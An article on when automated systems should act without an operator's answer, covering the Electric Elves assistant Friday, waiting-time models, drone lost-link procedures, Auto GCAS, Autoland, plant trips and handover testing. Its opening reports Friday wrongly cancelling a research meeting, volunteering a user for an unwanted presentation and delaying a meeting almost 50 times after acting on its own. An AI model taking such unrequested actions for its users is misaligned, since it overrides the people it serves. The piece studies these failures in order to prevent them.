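The Electric Elves project at the University of Southern California gave each member of a research group a software assistant called Friday. It tracked its user's location, told the other assistants if the user would be late, and could delay or cancel a meeting. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the first version learned from each user's past choices when to act alone and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, so when a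 user didn't reply, colleagues were left waiting in the meeting room.

The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted on its best guess. This worked better, but one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. In a separate failure, an assistant delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It applied a learned rule correctly, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

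A fixed limit on waiting time is the same for every decision, regardless of how soon the operator is likely to answer, how much better that answer would be than the system's guess, and how much harm the delay does.

### Putting a value on waiting

Scerri and colleagues replace the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence that sets who can make the decision and for how long. In their notation, H(5)A gives the human five minutes and then lets the automated system decide. H alone means waiting indefinitely for the human, and A alone means the system decides at once. D marks an action that allows more time for the decision, such as postponing a meeting.

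To compare strategies, a designer has to estimate four things:

- how good each party's decision is likely to be, counting the harm from mistakes
- how long the human takes to answer, including the spread of answer times
- how the cost of waiting grows
- how much time each time-buying action gains, and at what price

For a strategy that gives the human T minutes and then acts,

expected value = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [h − W(t)] dt + N(T) × [s − W(T)]

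Here h and s are the values of the human's and the system's decisions, and W(t) is the value lost by waiting t minutes. The probability density of an answer at time t is p(t), and N(T) is the chance that none has come by time T. The integral covers the cases in which the human answers by time T, and the last term covers the rest.

Suppose a plant computer asks the operator how to respond to a cooling fault. The operator's decision is worth 10 points and the computer's is worth 6. The operator takes five minutes to answer on average, and the chance of an answer in the next minute stays the same however long the computer has waited. Waiting t minutes subtracts 0.05t² points, which is 1.25 after five minutes and 5 after ten.

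Acting at once is worth 6 points and waiting indefinitely is worth 7.5. The best strategy, H(8)A, is worth about 8.0. Under H(8)A, the system asks the operator and acts on its own if there is no answer within eight minutes. The operator answers before that deadline about 80 percent of the time.

The eight minutes come from comparing the gain and the loss from waiting a moment longer. The gain is the chance that an answer arrives in that moment, multiplied by how much better it would be. The loss is the extra cost of delay. The computer should therefore keep waiting while

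response rate × (h − s) > marginal cost of delay

The response rate is one answer per five minutes, or 0.2 per minute, so the left side is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The marginal cost is the slope of 0.05t², or 0.1t, which reaches 0.8 at eight minutes.

If the harm from delay grew by the same amount every minute, neither side would change and no time limit would make sense. The computer should then either wait as long as it takes or not ask at all. Scerri and colleagues also find that waiting indefinitely can be the best strategy when the harm does not accelerate, even if the total could become large.

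The next table changes one assumption at a time and compares the best limit with a fixed five minutes.

| Case | Best limit | Value with best limit | Value with five-minute limit | Value of waiting indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 minutes | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| Computer's decision is worth only 1 | 18 minutes | 7.6 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Computer's decision is worth −10 | 40 minutes | 7.5 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
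| Operator takes an hour on average | 40 seconds | 6.0 | 5.1 | −350 |

A five-minute limit is nearly ideal in the original example but a poor choice when the computer's guess is likely to do harm, as when Friday cancelled the research meeting. The last row is also realistic, since Friday's users took about five minutes to answer at their desks and about an hour on a handheld device, so no single limit could suit both.

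A plant also has physical deadlines. Scerri and colleagues assume that the harm from waiting stops growing at some point, which is reasonable for a meeting that people have given up on. In a plant, the harm may jump at that point because a vessel overflows. The computer therefore has to take over early enough to finish acting before the jump, even if the formula gives a later time.

The example also assumes that silence gives no clue about whether anyone is there. Suppose instead that there is initially a 10 percent chance that the control room is empty. After eight minutes without an answer, that chance has risen to more than a third. The best limit falls to about six minutes, because a reply becomes less likely as the silence continues.

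### Buying time

Friday could gain time by postponing a meeting. A plant computer could cut throughput, and an aircraft can enter a holding pattern. If a tank has room for another 600 litres, with 100 litres a minute flowing in and 50 flowing out, it will be full in 12 minutes. Cutting the inflow to 75 litres a minute doubles that to 24 minutes but loses some production.

If the system pays a price c at time b to gain v minutes, the total cost of an answer at a later time t is

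W(b) + W(t − v) − W(b − v) + c

The costs up to the purchase remain, and later ones grow as if someone had turned the clock back by v minutes.

In the cooling example, suppose the computer can gain eight minutes by cutting the feed at minute 8. It is then back where it started, with an expected 8.0 points, compared with 6 for deciding immediately. The cut is therefore worth making if it loses less than 2 points. If it loses 1 point, the expected value of the whole strategy is about 8.2 points, only slightly more than before, because the operator has usually answered by minute 8.

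The calculation gives the same result at minute 16 and again at minute 24, so a computer that applied a constant penalty to each delay would keep delaying, much as happened with the meeting that was delayed almost 50 times. Scerri and colleagues dealt with this by increasing the penalty for repeated delays and ruling out a fourth. The system can then calculate that one long delay is better than many short ones.

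They also found that giving the operator more time to respond helps most when the chance of a response is neither very low nor very high. Extra minutes do not help if the operator is absent or would answer promptly anyway.

Some of these actions also limit what can be done later. An aircraft in a holding pattern burns fuel that it may need to reach another airport. Slowing a plant can upset it, much as the change of feed did at Toledo. A designer should therefore test a time-buying action as carefully as the final one.

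### Half a year of office use

The later version of Friday chose its strategies with a Markov decision process. This method lists the possible situations and the chance that each action leads from one to another, then calculates the best action in each. A single meeting had 2,800 possible situations, which differed in factors such as the time left and the user's location.

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, Friday arranged at least half of the meeting delays without being told to. According to Scerri and colleagues, it never repeated the serious mistakes of the first version. The remaining errors were typically small, such as asking a few minutes too early. Some people started arriving a minute or two early in case their assistant decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

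This evidence is encouraging but limited. The users included the researchers, and the only comparison was with an earlier version that everyone knew was unreliable. The planner also assumed that any answer from a user was correct, which would be dangerous with an operator in the middle of an alarm flood.

The researchers compared the planner's choices with the predictions of their equations for six combinations of meeting and location. The two largely agreed if one ignores the delays at the start of four of the planner's six strategies. These delays allowed the planner to gather more information about the user's location before asking, which the simpler equations did not account for.

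They also generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. In 70 percent of cases, the best strategy involved transferring control more than once. When waiting did little harm, giving the decision to the best decision-maker and waiting was usually enough. When the harm from delay grew quickly, the best strategy was usually to give that decision-maker a brief chance and then take the decision back.

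A fixed rule can be enough when conditions hardly vary. Friday also ran auctions to choose who would present at the weekly meeting, and these followed much the same pattern each time. The researchers replaced the planner for this task with three lines of code that waited a while and then decided. In a replay of three auctions, the code closed each one at nearly the same time as the planner. A plant that faces the same question every week may need only a well-chosen time limit.

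### Limits that users can set

Friday's users could forbid or require particular actions or situations without understanding the mathematics. Some stopped their assistants from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others insisted on making the decision themselves in certain circumstances, such as when they were in their offices. The planner then looked for the best strategy within those limits and avoided any earlier step that could lead to a forbidden situation.

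In one test, ten such rules, collected from all the users, removed 1,180 of 2,760 possible situations. The planner still had many options to choose from, so the rules could not have replaced it.

In a plant, an operator might forbid the computer from restarting a tripped compressor without approval. But if the rules forbid every action the computer could take alone, it will again wait indefinitely when the operator does not answer. An assessor should check that the rules still permit at least one safe fallback action in every situation where the operator might not answer.

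The same questions now arise for AI agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) suggest that transfer-of-control strategies could govern when such an agent acts, asks for information or approval, or returns control. The older models would have to account for uncertain results from tools, permissions, whether an action can be undone, and actions already under way when an answer arrives. Mirsky and colleagues make these proposals in a survey and report no test of them on current agents.

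### A checklist for silence

Many plants will not have good estimates of response rates or of the value of a decision. A designer can still take these precautions:

1. Name a second person to ask. Suppose the computer in the cooling example also alerts a supervisor after five minutes, and that the supervisor decides as well and answers as quickly as the operator. The expected value rises from 8.0 to about 8.7, and the computer can wait up to 16 minutes. The gain is smaller if the same emergency is keeping both people busy. Mirsky and colleagues warn that escalation does not help if the new person lacks the context, time or expertise to decide, so the alert should include what has happened and how long remains.
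2. Prefer a fallback that the operator can reverse. If being able to undo a mistake raised the value of the computer's decision from 6 to 8, the best limit would drop from eight minutes to four. Reducing the feed is usually easier to reverse than a full shutdown. Scerri and colleagues mention reversible actions only as future work, so their tests do not show how much these help.
3. Announce the fallback in advance. People nearby need to know what the system will do and when. Measure response times with the fallback in place, because operators may come to rely on it.
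4. Find out whether the message arrived. A console can acknowledge a message automatically even if nobody reads it. If it does not, a second message over the same connection will probably fail too, and the system should use another route.
5. Decide what a late answer does. An operator who approves one plan just after the computer has started another could leave the plant halfway between the two.

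When a pilot does not answer, air traffic controllers can check whether the radio is at fault. Under the FAA's *Chapter 10. Emergencies*, they can ask the pilot to turn or to change the signal from the transponder, the device that identifies the aircraft on radar. A pilot who can hear but not transmit can respond this way. If radio contact has not been re-established after five minutes, the controller treats the flight as suspicious and reports it to a supervisor.

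### When an uncrewed aircraft loses its link

Uncrewed aircraft have the most fully developed procedures for an operator who cannot respond. The remote pilot controls the aircraft through a command and control link, and the aircraft must continue to fly if that link fails. Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, in *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, describe the usual sequence:

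1. The link deteriorates, and the aircraft waits for a set decision time in case it recovers.
2. If it does not recover, the aircraft declares a lost link and its transponder sends the code 7400.
3. For a set period, the aircraft generally continues on its current route. This gives controllers time to notice the problem and move other traffic.
4. It then follows the rest of its programmed procedure, which might be to continue to its destination, divert to another airport or hold at a fixed point.
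5. If the link returns, the pilot and controllers agree how to resume normal flight.

A 2020 working paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) set the default decision time at 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport, and at four minutes elsewhere. This fits the rule for waiting, since delay is riskier in crowded airspace. It also shows that fixed limits can work if the designer sets a different one for each set of conditions.

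The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025), a draft that reproduces ICAO's international standard, distinguishes a short interruption from a lost link. After an interruption within the decision time, the aircraft can return to its normal state. Once the aircraft has declared the link lost, the remote pilot must take a deliberate action to resume control, so a returning signal alone cannot restore control to a pilot who is not ready. The standard also requires automatic monitoring of the link, with an alert if the monitor itself fails. The draft gives 26 November 2026 as the planned start date for these provisions.

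The operating rules for international flights may take longer. According to *B.3.1.8 RPASP*, a paper from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), ICAO's Air Navigation Commission has recommended postponing them to November 2030.

Controllers also need to know the fallback procedure in advance. In the United States, a lost-link procedure should include at least the route, the altitudes, the places where the aircraft will circle and the communication arrangements. PointSixtyFive's *5-2-6. Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, which reproduces FAA guidance, adds planned points for ending the flight if recovery is not feasible. Under the UK CAA's *Addition of SSR A7400 as a Special Purpose Code* (2026), operators flying beyond the pilot's sight in controlled airspace brief the affected controllers before the flight. If an aircraft sends code 7400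 but leaves the briefed route, controllers treat it as an unknown aircraft.

Transponder code 7400 has taken years to spread. The FAA's *UAS Lost Link* (2016) introduced it to American controllers but warned that some aircraft would still send 7600, the code for radio failure. ICAO's transponder standard now includes 7400, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Summary of Amendments Amendment 92 to Annex 10 Vol IV* (2026).

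A predictable route can still be a bad one. Sakakeeny and colleagues simulated 99 flights by an uncrewed cargo aircraft into Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas, among about 4,700 recorded flights from one day in January 2022. They counted the aircraft that came too close to it, with a horizontal limit of three nautical miles. Neither the simulated aircraft nor the recorded traffic manoeuvred to avoid the other, so the counts show how much work controllers would have had.

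| Route from Shreveport, Louisiana | Median number of aircraft that came too close |
|---|---|
| Normal flight plan | 5 |
| Standard lost-link procedure | 6 |
| Lost-link route around the busy airspace | 3 |

The standard procedure sent the aircraft straight over Dallas-Fort Worth International Airport, through the region's busiest airspace. Controllers could easily predict that path, but they would have had to move more traffic out of its way. From the other three directions, the standard procedure avoided most of this airspace and gave a median of three. The results come from one airport on one morning, but they are a good reason to test a fallback in the conditions where it will be used.

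A fallback can also depend on equipment that has already failed. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone on US border surveillance was flying near Nogales, Arizona, when the pilot's console locked up. The pilot switched to a second console without matching its controls to those of the first, a step the checklist required. FlightGlobal reports that a lever on the second console was in the fuel cut-off position, so changing consoles stopped the engine. The same kind of unprepared transfer makes a valve jump when a controller takes over, though the result here was far worse.

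The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. He shut down the ground station to trigger the lost-link procedure, which was meant to make the aircraft climb to 15,000 feet. Without an engine it could not climb, and it crashed. According to FlightGlobal's *NTSB issues recommendations to FAA on operating UAVs*, nobody on the ground was hurt, although the nearest house was within 300 feet. The NTSB blamed the missed checklist and the lack of an instructor in the control station, and listed repeated, unresolved console lockups among the contributing factors.

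The lost-link procedure would have suited an aircraft whose only fault was a broken link, but this aircraft's engine had stopped, and its link worked until the pilot cut it. A fallback should therefore check that the equipment it needs is working, and have a simpler alternative if it is not. For example, before a plant computer opens a backup cooling valve, it should check that there is water behind it.

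## Systems in service that act without a response

Fighter aircraft, business jets, airliners and process plants already have systems that act when a person does not respond, or before anyone could.

| System | What starts it | Warning beforehand | What it does | How a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter ground collision avoidance | Predicted path hits the ground | Prompt to pull up | Rolls level and climbs | Override it |
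| Garmin Autoland | Button, pilot inactivity or lost cabin pressure | Cabin-pressure warning, if that is the cause | Chooses an airport and lands | Disconnect the autopilot |
| Automatic collision avoidance in airliners | Instruction to climb or descend | Alert about nearby traffic | Flies the instruction | Disconnect the autopilot |
| Automatic emergency descent | Lost cabin pressure | Cabin-pressure warning | Descends to thicker air | Disconnect the autopilot |
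| Plant or reactor trip | Measurement passes a limit | Usually an alarm at an earlier limit | Stops the feed, heat source or reaction | Usually not possible once it starts |

### Ground collision avoidance in fighters

Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which the pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented or absorbed in a target, or a hard turn may have drained blood from the brain, leaving the pilot unconscious and unable to respond to a warning.

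The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. The system first prompts the pilot to avoid the ground, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article published by the US Air Force. If the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control. The pilot can override it at any time.

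The system has to meet three requirements, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. It must not lose control of the aircraft or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions can reasonably be a collision-avoidance system's lowest priority, because pilots who kept getting needless pull-ups during an attack would probably switch the system off and lose its protection entirely.

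The second requirement explains why the system waits until the last moment. It has to act at a height of

trigger height = height lost in the roll + height lost in the pull-up + safety margin

Suppose, for illustration, that a fighter is diving at 30 degrees at 250 metres per second, so it loses 125 metres of height every second. Rolling upright takes one second and uses 125 metres, the pull-up uses about 215, and the margin is 50, so the system has to act at 390 metres. A warning that gave the pilot two seconds to react would have to come 250 metres higher, at 640 metres. A pilot who routinely pulls out of such dives at 500 metres would get that warning every time but would never trigger the automatic pull-up.

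Waiting this long leaves the pilot almost no time to veto. That is acceptable here because a needless pull-up is brief and the pilot gets control back straight afterwards.

Shapiro describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet while the instructor called "recover" three times over the radio. The system pulled it up less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground. The instructor could not tell whether the student or the computer had saved the aircraft until they watched the recording.

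Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure in tests that ended in 2010. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives a count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Neither count is dated, so the larger one may include a later case. Both pilot counts already exceed the ten lives that the Air Force had predicted the system would save over the remaining service life of the F-16.

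This is the strongest service record of any system in this section, although the counts come from organisations that developed the system. They include only the crashes it prevented, not its needless pull-ups or failures to prevent a crash. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2016 that a test squadron was still testing fixes for problems found in the field. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes, but the saves alone cannot confirm that figure.

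The system was fully functional in the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study he had received left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. He obtained the hours, and his analysis helped persuade the Air Force to install the system.

### Autoland and the landing near Denver

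Garmin Autoland is for emergencies in which nobody on board can fly. It was first certified in May 2020, on a single-engine Piper. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the system is now available on more than 15 models, including business jets.

A passenger can start Autoland with a button, and Ryan (2026), in *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*, describes one aircraft with several buttons around the cabin. Autoland also starts by itself if the pilot has not touched the controls or equipment for a certain time, or if the cabin loses pressure. It then chooses an airport, taking into account weather, terrain and fuel, according to Ryan (2026), in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*. It broadcasts radio messages on the way, then lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

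Garmin Emergency Autoland had its first emergency use on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes a twin-engine turboprop that had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin rapidly lost pressure at 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on oxygen masks. The emergency systems engaged automatically, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and landed the aircraft there safely. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that nobody needed medical treatment.

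Autoland broadcast a radio message reporting "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes, although both pilots were conscious. Another crew heard one of them report on the emergency frequency, apparently through an oxygen mask, that the cabin had lost pressure, and then heard no more from him. The tower treated the aircraft as one without a working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and made other traffic wait.

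According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the pilots chose to leave Autoland on and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The operator also blamed the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems. The pilots could either let Autoland do everything or take back the whole flight. A graded handover would have suited them better, such as one that left Autoland flying while they chose the airport and handled the radio.

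The false message that the pilots were incapacitated was based on a cabin-pressure reading. Low pressure makes incapacitation likely, but pilots wearing oxygen masks may still be able to fly. A message reporting only that Autoland was active and the cabin had lost pressure would have been true whether or not the pilots could fly. It would also have left controllers more willing to believe a pilot on the radio.

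Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that the FAA was investigating, and AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* names the NTSB as well. The crew's employer, not either investigation, explained the crew's choice. By the employer's account, leaving the system on was a sensible precaution in case the pilots' oxygen failed too.

By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, and Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counts one recorded activation in a real emergency. One success is weak evidence, since a system that worked only half the time could easily have produced it. Certification flights give better evidence that the aircraft can land itself. But two capable pilots were watching during the emergency activation, on the Denver flight, so Autoland has not yet been used in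 a real emergency in which nobody on board could take over.

### Automatic collision avoidance and emergency descent

On most airliners, when the collision-avoidance system issues an instruction to climb or descend, the pilots fly the manoeuvre. In 2009 Airbus introduced an autopilot mode on the A380 that flies it for them if the autopilot is on. The pilots monitor the manoeuvre and can disconnect the autopilot.

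The main change is a faster and more consistent response. Suppose the instruction is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second, and comes 25 seconds before the two aircraft are closest. If we ignore the time needed to reach that rate, the aircraft gains 625 feet by responding immediately, 500 by responding after five seconds, and 375 by responding after ten. Climbing much faster than necessary could bring the aircraft close to other traffic, and the autopilot avoids this too. It also will not descend when the instruction is to climb, as one crew did in the 2002 collision over Germany.

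An unexpected automatic manoeuvre may startle a pilot and interrupt other work. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, raise this concern about a pilot flying alone, who has no colleague to help make sense of the manoeuvre. Their study of smaller airline crews assumes that the aircraft will have automatic collision avoidance, but cites no service record for it. The case for automatic collision avoidance therefore depends more on arguments about timing than on a comparison of real encounters.

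Automatic emergency descent is designed for emergencies that leave pilots less time to act. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, according to FAA guidance cited by Rutten and colleagues. In a manual response, the pilots put on masks before starting the descent, so if they are too slow with the masks, nobody starts it. An automatic system can start the descent at once, even if the pilots are late putting on their masks.

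Systems that act without a response could prevent accidents like the loss of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 in August 2005. The cabin did not pressurise as the aircraft climbed, and the pilots took the warning for a different fault. They lost consciousness, and the autopilot followed its programmed route until the fuel ran out. All 121 people on board died. The autopilot worked throughout, but nobody had designed it to descend when the cabin lacked oxygen.

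An automatic descent also needs to account for the terrain. Descending to 10,000 feet gives the pilots enough oxygen, but some peaks near Aspen rise above 14,000 feet, so a system that always descended to that altitude could fly the aircraft into a mountain.

### Trips in process and nuclear plants

Process plants use safety instrumented systems to stop a process before it becomes dangerous. Such a system has sensors, a logic unit that compares their readings with a trip limit, and equipment that acts, such as a valve that shuts off the feed. An alarm usually sounds before a reading reaches the trip limit, to give the operator a chance to correct the problem. If the reading still reaches the limit, the system acts without waiting for the operator to respond. Staff normally have to reset the system by hand before they can restart the process.

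To trip a typical pressurised-water reactor, the protection system cuts the current to the electromagnets that hold the control rods above the core. The rods fall in and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. A power failure has the same effect. Many trip valves have a spring that closes them if power or air pressure fails. In these designs, losing the signal stops the process, so a broken wire may cause a needless shutdown but does not leave the plant unprotected.

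Engineers keep trips separate from normal control because one fault could otherwise both cause an upset and disable the protection against it. In an illustrative case, a vessel has one dangerous rise in level every ten years, and its trip fails one time in 100. If the control and trip systems are fully separate, the vessel overflows about once in 1,000 years. But if they share a level sensor, a false low reading makes the controller keep filling the vessel and also prevents the trip from acting. If such readings cause one in ten of the dangerous rises, the vessel overflows about once in 92 years. A better logic unit would hardly help, because most of the risk then comes from the shared sensor.

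An automatic trip can act when nothing is wrong. If a false trip stops a 1,000-megawatt power plant for a day and electricity sells for $60 a megawatt-hour, the plant loses about $1.4 million in sales. Shutting down and restarting also strain equipment and put the process through conditions that operators see less often. After several false trips, staff may be tempted to bypass the system.

Designers can reduce false trips by having several sensors vote. In the next example, each sensor has a 2 percent chance of missing a real danger and a 5 percent chance per year of giving a false signal. The sensors fail independently, and false signals last long enough to overlap.

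| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a false trip in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 2% | 5% |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 0.04% | 9.75% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 3.96% | 0.25% |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.12% | 0.73% |

With two sensors, the designer can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both, so it is common where both errors have serious consequences. The calculation fails if one cause affects all the sensors at once, as ice probably did to the airspeed probes on Air France Flight 447.

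A plant can often use such a simple fallback because it can reach a safe state by stopping. Closing the feed to a vessel takes one valve and a few seconds. An aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its safe state is on a runway. Autoland has to choose the runway, reach it, configure the aircraft and land, and any of these steps can fail. Aircraft therefore need far more capable automation than plants do to cover for an absent operator.

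Stopping a process can still leave work to do. Right after a reactor trips, radioactive decay still produces heat at about 6 or 7 percent of full power. For a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts, that is roughly 200 megawatts, and it declines only gradually. The reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi tripped correctly when the earthquake struck in March 2011. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

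Operators can also defeat a safety system after it has started correctly. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor tripped and the emergency cooling pumps started automatically. The operators reduced the flow because a misleading level reading made them think the reactor's cooling system held too much water, and about half the core melted. The accident is a good reason to restrict how soon anyone can turn such a safety system off, but a complete ban on doing so would cause trouble when the system itself is at fault.

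In a refinery, stopping one unit can overload another. At Toledo, the shutdown that followed the morning leak left only one place for the naphtha to flow. An assessor should therefore check that each trip leaves both the stopped unit and its neighbours safe.

### Ten minutes without a pilot at the controls

An ordinary autopilot can keep an aircraft safe for a while without detecting that anything has happened to the pilot. On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was flying from Frankfurt to Seville with 205 people on board when the captain went to the toilet. The times below come from CIAIAC's *Incident occurred on 17 February 2024 to aircraft Airbus A321* (2024), the report by Spain's accident investigators.

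| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:31:30 | The captain leaves the flight deck |
| 10:32:06 | The co-pilot has a seizure |
| 10:34:51 | An air traffic controller begins three calls, with no answer |
| 10:39:27 | The captain first tries to get back in |
| 10:41:52 | The captain enters the emergency door code |
| 10:42:04 | The captain gets in after the co-pilot opens the door by hand |

The autopilot followed the planned route for roughly ten minutes with no pilot supervising it. The captain then took control and landed in Madrid about 20 minutes later.

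During the first 46 seconds of the seizure, the co-pilot switched off one of the flight-control computers, changed the weather radar setting and pushed hard on the right rudder pedal. The aircraft rolled five degrees before the autopilot corrected it. The push reached 488 newtons, which is within the range of 450 to 500 newtons that CIAIAC gives for moving the pedal far enough to disconnect the autopilot. This suggests that the autopilot came close to disconnecting, although SKYbrary's *A321, en-route, northeast of Madrid Spain, 2024* states that disconnection would have taken a much higher force. CIAIAC also found three other cases in European records in which a pilot suddenly became incapacitated and moved the controls. The autopilot disconnected in two of them, but a second pilot was there to take over.

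A simple inactivity detector would also have missed the start of the seizure, because it would have counted the co-pilot's movements as normal switch and pedal inputs. It might have worked later, once the inputs stopped. But pilots often go a long time without touching anything in cruise, so a short time limit would cause many false alarms.

The unanswered radio calls were an early clue. But another Lufthansa aircraft contacted the next control sector at about the same time, and the first controller assumed it was the one that had not answered and that the silence was harmless.

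Lufthansa had required a second authorised person on the flight deck whenever a pilot left, but dropped the rule because it judged that it did not improve safety. CIAIAC concluded that such a person could have noticed the seizure quickly, alerted the crew and opened the door. It recommended that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) tell airlines about the incident and ask them to reassess the risk.

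### Airliners with one pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls for much longer. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly during the cruise while the other slept. Later, a single pilot would operate the whole flight. EASA commissioned a study of whether either arrangement could be as safe as flying with two pilots. Rutten and colleagues' report covers the first proposal, with each solo period lasting up to about two and a half hours.

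Rutten and colleagues found that detecting an incapacitated pilot was one of the main difficulties. In a 1971 simulation that they cite, a fellow pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice subtle incapacitation, averaging a minute and a half. They judge that current sensors cannot match this. If cabin crew checked every 15 minutes, a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

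Waking the second pilot causes another delay. Sleep inertia, the impaired thinking that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes. If detection takes a minute and a half, the automation may have to fly the aircraft for more than half an hour before a fully alert pilot can take over. By contrast, the captain of the Lufthansa flight was awake and a few steps from the door. A sudden loss of pressure would be worse, because the sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask.

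The pilot left flying may not be fully alert either. In an A320 simulator, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. In A350 simulator experiments published by EASA, one pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose an unsuitable diversion airport. The crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned.

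In one more favourable result, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just broken off a solo period. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the test left out much of the delay that matters most. The test also included few crews, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". Flying with one pilot in cruise could still be as safe, since the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned monitoring systems, and a better design might solve some of the problems. But a manufacturer that wants to remove a safeguard should have to show that its replacement works, and on this evidence no manufacturer has done so.

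As of 2026, large airliners in Europe still need two pilots. EASA has shifted its rulemaking to "smart cockpit" technology for two-pilot crews, including systems that monitor pilots' alertness and detect incapacitation. It will consider smaller crews only if experience in normal two-pilot flying shows that the technology improves safety. Starting with two pilots makes sense because a second pilot can notice when the monitor misses a problem or raises a false alarm, and airlines can learn how often each happens before anyone flies alone.

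## Testing a handover design

Most handover designs need to be tested before they enter service, because the first real takeover may happen during an accident. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, point out that aviation's safety assurance currently relies on passing authority to a person when an automated function causes a safety concern. The takeover is therefore part of the safety case and needs testing as much as the software does.

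### The order of a test

1. Choose the scenarios. Past incidents and the tightest time budgets are good places to start.
2. Include failures that the operators do not expect.
3. Decide what to measure, and which results would count as a fail, before anyone sees the data.
4. Run the same scenarios under manual control and with automation whose level never changes.
5. Keep measuring once the system is in service.

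The FAA's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2003) requires testing automation with the rest of the system, in realistic conditions and with representative users, both when the automation works and when it fails.

Designers first have to decide what counts as a failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argue that definitions have often been too narrow or too broad, and describe three aviation events that narrow definitions exclude. A test in which the automation only ever switches itself off would miss an accident like the one at Strasbourg, where the autopilot was apparently working. Some scenarios should therefore have the automation give wrong advice, or work perfectly towards the wrong target.

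The timing of the failure matters too. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that after about 20 minutes people were much worse at detecting failures in automation of constant reliability than in automation whose reliability varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very well in both cases. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) gave people a single failure in a half-hour session. People were more likely to miss it if it came near the end rather than near the start, or if they had other tasks to do. A short test with frequent failures and no other tasks will therefore make almost any design look better than it is.

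Comparing a handover design with manual control shows whether the scenario was simply hard. Comparing it with fixed automation shows whether changing the level of automation adds anything, since an adaptive system may look good only because any automation helps. The automation should also run unsupervised where this is safe to simulate. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 100 studies in which people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever was better alone.

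### What to measure

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time, including the slowest cases | Time from the first cue to the right action | Whether the operator understood the fault |
| Quality of control afterwards | Time outside limits, or the largest deviation | Luck, such as a fault that was fading anyway |
| Situation awareness | Pause the simulator and ask about current readings | What the operator would have noticed unprompted |
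| Workload | Ratings, or performance on a second task | Whether a relaxed operator is paying attention |
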